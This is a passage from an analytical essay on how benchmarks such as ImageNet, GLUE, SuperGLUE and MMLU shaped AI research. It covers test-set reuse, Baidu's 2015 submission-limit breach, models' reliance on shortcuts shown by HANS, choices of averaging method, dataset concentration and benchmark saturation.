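In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether ImageNet's photographs were special. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 training photographs in each, and made it as different as they could in other ways. They drew the photographs from a huge web crawl and chose them by how well their captions matched a category's definition, with no human checking. None of the categories appear in ImageNet, and many of the labels are wrong. A program correctly identified which of the two datasets a photograph came from 97% of the time.

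They then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, from scratch on the new data. To avoid biasing the results towards the answer they expected, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the proportional gains were nearly identical. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

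This is strong evidence that ImageNet's particular subject matter was replaceable. If the field had adopted another collection of that size in 2010, the famous designs would probably have looked like improvements there too. But researchers invented all nine designs with ImageNet available, and eight of them after AlexNet had won. The experiment can't reveal designs that researchers would have invented for a different benchmark, or designs they abandoned because they didn't improve ImageNet scores. It also keeps dataset size fixed, and size is the feature of ImageNet that most plausibly mattered.

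ImageNet's error rate probably didn't cause the turn to deep learning, but it seems to have made the turn in computer vision earlier and much more sudden. Cheap processors and large collections of labelled photographs would very likely have led the field to deep learning within a few years, as the example of speech researchers suggests. But those resources alone are very unlikely to have changed the methods of nearly all the competitors in one year.

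### Did ImageNet distort what researchers built?

By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing their designs on the same ImageNet photographs for years, so they might have been getting better at those photographs rather than at recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original method as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing website, upload period and instructions for the workers who checked the labels.

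Every model did worse. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which undid about five years of progress. It was also a far bigger change than the margin by which Microsoft had beaten the human annotator. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

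Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's error rates on the old and new test photographs, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its error rates on the much larger collections from which those photographs were drawn. The first part is the effect of fitting models to the old test. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two collections. The third is chance, which can account for only about one percentage point with 10,000 photographs.

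A single model can't separate the first part from the second, but a long series of models can. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test, the later models should have gained less on the new one. They gained slightly more. Accuracy on the new test was roughly

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so a model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old photographs improved from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by using only the easiest ones. As a ranking, then, ImageNet survived years of competition remarkably well. As a statement of how often a program would recognise an object, its score was unreliable even for photographs from the same website. Salaudeen and Hardt mention a harsher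 test, ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and on which accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined datasets collected for practical purposes, including pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and microscope images of human proteins. For designs later than VGG, a network from 2014, ten extra points on ImageNet usually brought less than half a point on the practical task. The exceptions were the wildlife pictures, which gained about 1.1 points, and the protein images, which gained 2.9.

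Earlier work had found more encouraging evidence that success on ImageNet carries over to other datasets, but it used standard research datasets, many of which also consist of photographs from the web. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports results for 500 randomly generated convolutional networks trained on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well at recognising insects, but they tended to do worse on a dataset of power lines. Random designs are a stricter test than famous ones, which include many improvements that help almost everywhere, but they are less relevant to what researchers actually built.

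These results are compatible with ImageNot. Its photographs are strange, but it is still a very large collection of web images in 1,000 categories. ImageNet seems to be a good guide to problems of that kind, but an electricity company inspecting its lines has a different kind of problem. In its later years, ImageNet seems moderately to blame for misdirecting research, because researchers put enormous effort into designs that raised the score and many practical users got little from it. The early years look much better, because the switch to deep networks was useful nearly everywhere.

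### Baidu's extra submissions

The clearest misconduct came from Baidu. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* reported that in 2015 the company claimed a top-5 error of 4.58%, compared with about 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Teams could submit results to the organisers' test server at most twice a week. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, when the limit would have allowed about 48. Over five days in March, the team made more than 40 submissions.

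Extra submissions help because a team can try many slightly different versions and publish the luckiest. If 200 versions were equally good and made unrelated mistakes on 100,000 test photographs, the best would score about 0.18 percentage points better than the average by chance. Baidu's lead over Google was only a little larger. Real versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so luck would have helped less. But the organisers also worried that the team could have used the test results to decide which methods to develop further, and no simple calculation can limit how much that could have helped.

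The organisers asked the team to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. Its leader, Ren Wu, apologised for exceeding the submission limit, and Baidu later dismissed him, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Opening 30 accounts would not have helped the team build a better product, so the affair is good evidence that ImageNet's score had become valuable in itself. It is weak evidence about 2012, when the score was much less famous. Recht and colleagues' results also suggest that this kind of selection did little damage to the field as a whole.

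### ImageNet now

The classification contest ended in 2017, with the winning error at 2.25%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new human judgments of the photographs and found that several models matched those judgments better than ImageNet's original labels did. It suggested that the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness for evaluation.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most common metric in visual recognition, usually measured with the labels from 2012. They relabelled the standard validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the photographs should have more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. The team traced another, labelled as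 a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it shows a sidewinder, an American snake.

With the corrected labels, accuracy rises by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet in the usual way, but by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. This is probably because the first group trained on labels made by the same process, and so learned to predict some of the labellers' mistakes. Vision researchers still report ImageNet accuracy in nearly every paper on a new design, to compare it with earlier work. The number now has little influence outside their field, and AI companies advertise their models with other scores.

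## What did GLUE lead language researchers to build?

Before 2018, most programs that dealt with the meaning of text did one job. A program that sorted film reviews into good and bad could not also tell whether two questions on a website were duplicates. *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation), by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), introduced a benchmark designed to "favor and encourage" models that share knowledge across tasks. GLUE is a useful case for studying how benchmarks steer research because its designers announced in advance what they hoped people would build.

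### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE combines nine English tasks from existing datasets. Two involve single sentences, where a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) or whether a film review is favourable (SST-2). In MRPC and QQP, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar they are. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in WNLI, what a pronoun refers to. The training sets range from 634 examples for WNLI to 393,000 for MNLI.

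A system's headline score is the plain average

$$\text{GLUE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is its score on task $t$, out of 100. If a task has two metrics, $s_t$ is their average. Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers, but CoLA and STS-B use correlations. MRPC and QQP partly use F1, which combines the share of a system's claimed matches that are right with the share of real matches that it finds.

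In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated the human score at 87.1. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test examples. They called the estimate conservative, and it probably is. On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7, while Google's model BERT scored 83.5. On QQP, the duplicate-question task, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1, but it had trained on 364,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched the official labels, so some of BERT's lead on this task probably came from familiarity with the dataset's quirks. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

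### From 70 to 88 in fifteen months

| System | Date | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch | April 2018 | 70.0 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 72.8 |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 80.5 |
| MT-DNN (Microsoft) | May 2019 | 83.9 |
| *Human baseline* | May 2019 | 87.1 |
| XLNet (Carnegie Mellon and Google) | July 2019 | 88.4 |

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put their model's 7.7-point lead over GPT on GLUE near the top of the abstract. That lead made BERT as influential among language researchers as AlexNet had been in computer vision. Nine months later, XLNet scored 1.3 points above the human baseline.

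WNLI, a task with only 146 test questions, contributed a lot to the final gains in GLUE scores. For about a year, no system beat the 65.1% that anyone could get on it by giving the same answer every time, and many teams submitted that answer. Then researchers found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. Because WNLI is one of nine equally weighted tasks, a rise of that size adds 2.8 points to the average, more than twice XLNet's margin over the human score.

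### SuperGLUE and MMLU

GLUE's designers soon replaced it with *SuperGLUE*. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) called for new tasks, received about 30 proposals and chose eight tasks, including harder questions about short passages. People scored 89.8, while the best version of BERT scored 71.5. They expected that closing the gap would take "substantive innovations in a number of core areas".

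Systems passed the human baseline in less than two years. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) lists two systems above it by May 2021, led by Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3. These systems included some new ideas, but much of the improvement came from applying BERT's general recipe on a larger scale. Google's T5, which scored 89.3, had 11 billion adjustable numbers, more than 30 times as many as BERT.

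The human baseline was again a weak point. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that SuperGLUE's human scores are unreliable. Four of them came from earlier papers and SuperGLUE's creators collected the other four, so the overall human score of 89.8 combines results from several groups of people tested under several procedures.

MMLU, released in 2020, took over as the score that developers quoted. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, which models usually answer without any training on the task. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the leading models scored around 90%, roughly the MMLU paper's estimate for human experts.

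Leading developers no longer advertise GLUE or SuperGLUE scores, though researchers who work on small models and cheap training methods still use GLUE. MMLU has also mostly fallen out of use, but it lasted longer, and a multilingual version was still appearing in product launches at the end of 2025.

### What the average rewarded

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. In pretraining, the network processed about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. It learned to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides, and to tell whether one sentence had really followed another. Neither task needed human labels. In fine-tuning, the researchers added one small layer to the network and trained a separate copy on each GLUE task. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips, so almost all of the computation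 was in pretraining, which every task could share.

GLUE's plain average of task scores suits pretraining very well. RTE has 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000, but they count equally. A system that learns each task from scratch has little data to learn from on RTE, whereas a pretrained one has already learned a good deal of English. GLUE's designers correctly predicted that the small datasets would eventually make models trained separately for each task, without pretraining, uncompetitive.

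GLUE's average score also rewarded larger models and included no penalty for the extra computing they needed. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two versions, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. With WNLI excluded because they considered it broken, the larger version averaged 82.1 and the smaller 79.6. About three-fifths of that gain came from CoLA and RTE, which together supply some 11,000 of nearly a million training examples. Scores on two other small tasks hardly changed, so scarce data isn't the whole explanation.

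In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) centred their criticism on this omission. They compared what raises a model's leaderboard rank with what raises its utility, the economist's term for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. People who run a model care about its size, speed and energy use, and about whether it copes with unusual inputs or treats groups of people equally, but none of this affects its rank. Any improvement in accuracy is also useful to them, but a model's rank rises only if the improvement moves it past a rival. In the paper's example, simple methods get 78% and 81% on a task and the state of the art is a BERT-based model at 92%. Many users would be happy with a light model at 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard.

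Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require every entry to report size, energy use and response time, so that users could re-rank the models. This seems sensible. Their claim about incentives is harder to assess, because researchers did build small models. DistilBERT, released in 2019, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept about 97% of its performance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention DistilBERT themselves, and reply that there would be more such work if leaderboards rewarded it. That is plausible, but GLUE also helped the people who built small models, since it gave them a quick way to show how little performance their models had lost.

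### Did GLUE produce BERT?

BERT's basic design is older than GLUE, so GLUE can't have caused it. By 2015, researchers were already pretraining networks on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning them. GLUE's own first baselines used ELMo, an earlier pretrained model, and GPT came out only two months after GLUE. Devlin and colleagues also cite computer vision, where researchers routinely adapted networks trained on ImageNet to other images. If any benchmark suggested BERT's design, it was more likely ImageNet than GLUE.

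BERT would probably have become famous without GLUE. It also set records on SQuAD, a well-known question-answering test. On SWAG, where systems choose the most likely continuation of a sentence, it beat the test creators' baseline by 27 points. BERT and GLUE raised each other's reputations, and GLUE gained at least as much as BERT did.

The case that GLUE steered research is stronger for the models that came after BERT. GLUE gave teams with a new pretraining method an obvious way to prove it, and XLNet and others arrived within a year. But Google had also released BERT's code and trained weights, so anyone with a modest budget could build on them. That release alone would have produced a great deal of work on BERT-like models, and no comparison separates its effect from GLUE's.

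OpenAI's choice of models is the best evidence that GLUE's influence had limits. GPT read text only from left to right, which suits writing, while BERT used the words on both sides, which suits judging existing sentences. GLUE has no writing tasks, and SuperGLUE's designers ruled out some because automatic scores like BLEU were too unreliable. At equal size, and again without WNLI, BERT scored 79.6 on GLUE and GPT scored 75.1. A laboratory that cared mainly about GLUE would have switched to BERT's approach, but OpenAI kept building left-to-right models. In 2020 its GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, when the best fine-tuned system had 89.0. Today's chatbots descend mainly from the GPT line.

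### High scores from shortcuts

MNLI is GLUE's largest task, and BERT got 84% of it right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were doing this partly by matching words. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the right answer is usually that the second follows from the first. They found 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

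Researchers built a test called HANS to check whether models trained on MNLI relied on three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. For each shortcut, they wrote ten sentence templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. In one example where a shortcut fails, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", though both sentences use the same words. The researchers chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, and used verbs that appear in the relevant constructions in MNLI. Random guessing would score about 50%. They trained the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS.

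| The second sentence consists of ... | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| words from the first, in any order | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase from the first | 98% | 16% |

BERT got none of the examples right when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. Three older models did as badly or worse overall. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they were evidently not relying on the shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

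McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT's score on HANS rose to practically 100%. Some of this gain came from learning the templates, because BERT still failed on several sentence types when they were withheld from training. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark scores were almost the same for a version that relied on the shortcuts nearly every time and one that almost never did.

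HANS undermines the inference that a model scoring nearly as well as people on MNLI also understands sentences nearly as well as they do. Sentences like those in HANS are rare in ordinary text, which is why the shortcuts worked, and BERT's improvement over earlier models was still useful for many practical purposes. A similar gap was visible in GLUE itself, which included a set of hand-made inference examples that did not count towards the average. When the average passed the human baseline, the best system's score on this set was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect, while six language researchers had averaged 0.80. Current models have little trouble with HANS-style sentences.

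### Which average?

Computer engineers had argued about averages long before GLUE. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) reports a 2021 talk by John Mashey, who helped create the processor benchmark SPEC. SuperGLUE's leaderboard reminded him of the 1980s, when every computer maker published long tables of results that could not be compared.

SPEC runs a set of real programs on a processor and expresses its speed on each as a multiple of the speed of an old reference machine. It then takes the geometric mean, which for $n$ scores is

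$$\text{GM} = (x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose computer X runs one program twice as fast as computer Y and another at half the speed. The arithmetic mean of X's relative speeds is $(2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25$, so X looks 25% faster. But if X is the reference machine, Y looks 25% faster by the same calculation. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

Switching means can also reorder language models.

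| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 98 | 64 | 81.0 | 79.2 |

Model B has the higher arithmetic mean, but Model A has the higher geometric mean, which depends on ratios. A's score is 25% higher than B's on the second task, while B's is only 22.5% higher on the first.

Mashey preferred the geometric mean, and Church and Alonso recommend using it for language models, with each score divided by the human score. The argument is convincing for processors but weaker for percentages of correct answers, because the result depends on whether one counts right answers or mistakes. Model A's error rates are 20% and 20%, and Model B's are 2% and 36%. Their geometric means are 20% and about 8.5%, so B is now far ahead. The arithmetic mean at least gives the same ranking either way.

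Mashey's other two objections are better. The first is that GLUE and SuperGLUE average scores measured in different units. A system that gives the same answer to every question gets 65.1 on WNLI, which is scored by the percentage of correct answers, and 0 on CoLA, which is scored by a correlation, though it understands no more of one than the other. The second is that the comparison with people depended on one unusual task. Mashey found this for ERNIE 3.0, and the same is true of DeBERTa in the scores that Shavrina and Malykh list. DeBERTa led people by 90.3 to 89.8 over eight tasks, but without MultiRC, a reading task on which the human score was unusually low, people lead by 93.1 to 92.3.

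The choice of mean mattered less here. Shavrina and Malykh report that the geometric mean puts people back in first place on SuperGLUE, but their calculation includes two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out. With those tests included, people also lead on the arithmetic mean. On the official eight tasks, switching to the geometric mean increases DeBERTa's lead from 0.5 to 0.8 points, because the low human score on MultiRC lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean.

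### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no choice of tasks or averages could have fixed the underlying problem. The title comes from a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

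Raji and colleagues' argument is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. DARPA's speech competitions had a definite practical task, so one could ask whether the test resembled it. "Language understanding" is not a definite task, and no theory of language specifies which tasks a test of it should include. Any dataset meant to represent it is a particular collection of texts that somebody chose for particular reasons. Raji and colleagues argue that if the tests measured general ability, their designers would have chosen the tasks systematically, but instead they used what was available. SuperGLUE's selection criteria support this argument. Its designers required tasks that were difficult for current systems and easy for educated people, with a simple format and a suitable licence. These rules are sensible for running a competition, but they don't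 produce a representative sample of language tasks.

Every test is finite, but its score is still useful if it predicts performance outside the test. People accept a driving test of a few miles as evidence of how someone will drive on other roads. SPEC scores seem to work the same way for computers. Buyers run programs that SPEC's designers have never seen, yet Church and Alonso regard SPEC as proof that one number can usefully describe a general-purpose machine. SPEC's founders first proposed two numbers, but customers found that too complicated and insisted on one.

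Broad suites also limit the reward for a trick. A method that exploits a quirk of one dataset improves one ninth of the GLUE score, while a better pretrained model improves nearly all of it. The WNLI episode shows that one ninth can still matter when scores are close. But WNLI could not have produced BERT's lead over GPT, since neither model had made any progress on it, and BERT's gains carried over to SQuAD and SWAG, which were not part of GLUE.

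GLUE works fairly well for ranking pretraining methods, and Raji and colleagues do not dispute that such benchmarks are useful. They grant that GLUE could in principle test whether knowledge of language learned on one task helps with another. Their objection succeeds against the wider claim that GLUE measures general language understanding. A processor that does well on SPEC's programs will very rarely do very badly on similar ones, whereas BERT could score 84% on MNLI and zero on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

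## Did competition on benchmarks narrow AI research?

By 2020, most researchers who worked on images or text were training deep neural networks, and many tested their work on the same few datasets. Critics blame this on competition for high scores. There is fairly good evidence that AI research narrowed in these years, but much weaker evidence that competition was the reason. It is even harder to count the good ideas that researchers dropped because of low scores.

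### Fewer datasets

Papers With Code was a website where volunteers, helped by software from Facebook's AI laboratory, recorded which papers used which datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took 49,008 uses from its records, spread over 133 research tasks such as image generation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times that papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of these numbers, the coefficient is

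$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The double sum adds up the differences in usage between all pairs of datasets, and the factor in front corrects a bias in small samples. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one.

Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one 70 times and the other three 10 times each. The coefficient is then 0.60, the median Koch and colleagues found for 2020. Their statistical model, which adjusts for the size and age of each task, predicts a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of that size would take the most-used dataset from about 62 uses in every 100 to 70, which is a noticeable change but hardly a collapse of variety.

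The website's coverage also improved over the same years, from 39% of the 2015 papers at ten leading conferences to 69% of the 2020 papers. This could explain part of the trend, but probably not much of it, because the papers on the site accounted for at least 86% of citations in every year and a different measure of evenness showed the same trend.

Language research was a partial exception. Concentration grew more slowly there than in other fields in every version of the main model, and in some versions it did not grow at all. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the team added smaller tasks.

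Researchers often borrowed a famous dataset even though their own field had produced others. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been created for that task, but papers used a borrowed one 57.8% of the time. Vision researchers borrowed far more than language researchers. In image generation, only about 7% of papers tested on data designed for image generation. This is the study's best sign that fame matters, since researchers passed over specialised datasets. But a famous dataset may also be larger or cleaner, and it makes comparison with earlier work easier.

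In a separate count of 43,140 dataset uses, Koch and colleagues also found that more than half involved datasets introduced by twelve institutions, mostly elite and Western. They credited each dataset to its last author's institution, so one very popular dataset can put a university on the list. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had been paid for entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Some concentration is desirable, because large datasets are expensive to build and sharing them spares others the cost. But it also gives the builders considerable influence over what other people work on.

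*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same website to examine 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only about half of them had results from three or more different dates. The most popular 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as the other 95% combined, and the top 10% of language datasets were used in as many as the other 90%. The researchers estimated that the website recorded only about a third of all state-of-the-art results, so some benchmarks that seemed neglected may have had users it missed.

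They also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did. This is consistent with leaderboards attracting researchers, but people are also more likely to build a leaderboard for a dataset they expect to succeed. Half the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset through a competition made no clear difference.

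### How quickly do benchmarks wear out?

When many people work on the same benchmark, they may soon leave little room for improvement. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. In 460 of them the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved, and in 241 it stayed flat before jumping. A record may stay flat because systems have reached the ceiling, or because researchers have lost interest or run out of ideas.

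Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation directly on 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the best score on each, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce. For a benchmark with $n$ questions, their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}.$$

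If the top five models have nearly the same score, $R$ is close to 0 and $S$ is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when $S$ is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

That number depends heavily on the index's use of $\sqrt{n}$. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. The usual formula for sampling error uses $n$ instead, which would make the index practically zero, because a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is far too large to be luck. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. They report that switching to $n$ leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, but that only 18% of them stay in the same category of saturation.

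The index also measures crowding at the top of the leaderboard, whatever the top score is. A benchmark on which five models all score 30% would count as saturated, although no model has come close to solving it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from true saturation. So "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is a reasonable summary of their index, but it doesn't mean that models have mastered nearly half of the tasks.

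Their findings about the causes of saturation also need careful reading. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but the formula makes this almost inevitable, because the same gap in scores gives a lower $S$ when $n$ is larger. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. They also conclude that keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell.

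One advantage of rapid saturation is that no single benchmark can hold the field's attention for as long as ImageNet did. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that leading developers published between 2022 and late 2025. But *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the benchmarks developers highlight mostly test science, engineering and especially mathematics, even when the benchmarks' creators claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general.

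A lack of benchmarks doesn't always keep developers away from a problem. In earlier work, Ott and colleagues compared the tasks that doctors and nurses wanted AI to take over with the clinical datasets available for testing it. Help with documentation and administration was among the most urgent needs, but there were no benchmarks for it. AI note-taking has since become common in hospitals because they were willing to pay for it.

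### One family of methods

Koch and Peterson estimated how many AI papers appeared on each of the main machine learning methods between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing quickly, the other methods' share of papers shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". The word describes the field's attention and money better than its paper counts, since researchers seem to have published about as much on the other methods as before.

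They argue that benchmarks encouraged this. If reviewers want state-of-the-art accuracy, a young researcher's safest plan is to make a small improvement to the best existing system, and after 2012 that was nearly always a deep network. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance" because it guaranteed at least some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

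But Koch and Peterson also attribute much of the narrowing to other causes. Neural networks could make better use of graphics processors and huge datasets than rival methods could. The companies that owned the data and processors had also become the main funders of AI research. In 2022 the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Even without leaderboards, companies would probably have favoured a method that reliably improved as they spent more.

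A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled. Large networks were also hard to understand, so reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything other than a benchmark. This is plausible and would explain why the preference for accuracy grew stronger after 2012, when benchmarks had already existed for 25 years. It also makes the effect of benchmarks almost impossible to isolate, because benchmarks and deep learning strengthen each other.

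Some researchers objected to trading rigour for better results. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a 2007 paper. In their speech they recalled how strictly the conference had once enforced mathematical rigour, and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied angrily that keeping to methods with a good theory, when others worked better, was like "looking for your lost car keys under the street light". The same criticism applies to benchmarks, which direct researchers towards the problems they measure.

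### What researchers say about the pressure

Counts of papers can't show why people chose their methods. The interviews behind *The Trust Paradox* come closer, but there were only eight. Three participants worked on language, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. The interviewer found them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts.

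All three language researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best current models, and none of the other five reported such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper didn't use a larger model, which the researcher had no means of running. Another avoided the competition by looking for small areas where leading models did badly, so for that person, at least, leaderboards encouraged variety.

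Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew. These findings weaken the study's main claim that all eight distrusted rankings but used them anyway. Some participants probably formed their opinion of rankings during the interview, when the researcher showed them examples.

The sample included no professors, conference organisers or company researchers, who have more say over what gets published and funded. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews. By the study's own account, its results don't generalise, and it did not measure any effect on publication or funding. The study is useful mainly as a reminder that "AI researchers" don't all face the same incentives, and that a ranking language researchers resent may barely affect people outside language research.

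### Ideas that arrive too early

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that benchmarks eliminate ideas before anyone can see what those ideas are good for. They borrow the term "exaptation" from evolutionary biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and became useful for another. Some of the bones in the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Similarly, graphics processors were designed to draw video games and later became useful for AI.

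Researchers can find a second use for an idea only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime. If reviewers and funders demand competitive scores now, work that would prove valuable later loses support. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax". They worry about it most in AI safety research, but their historical cases concern AI research as a whole.

In machine translation, for example, researchers described a neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s. Those systems had years of tuned settings, shared software and evaluation habits behind them, and a new approach had to match all of this at once to look respectable. Lotfi and colleagues grant that neural translation eventually did well on benchmarks. They also say that it became competitive only when computing power, data and training methods had matured, which seems to explain most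 of the delay without reference to benchmarks. More patient funders could have kept more people working on neural translation in 2000, but those researchers would still have lacked the processors of 2014.

A second case is the generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, in which one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The inventors did not claim that their images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough" for NeurIPS. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues present this as an example of what evaluation by scores can miss, but it is at least as good an example of reviewers accepting a promising idea that had no record score.

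Their account of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, has a similar problem. Attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of every other word in a passage, came out of machine translation and later helped biologists when DeepMind adapted it to predict the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit the idea to a community of language researchers that had its own standards. But translation researchers had competed on BLEU scores since 2002, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented BLEU scores as its main results. The field cared a great deal about a benchmark and still produced an idea with uses far beyond translation.

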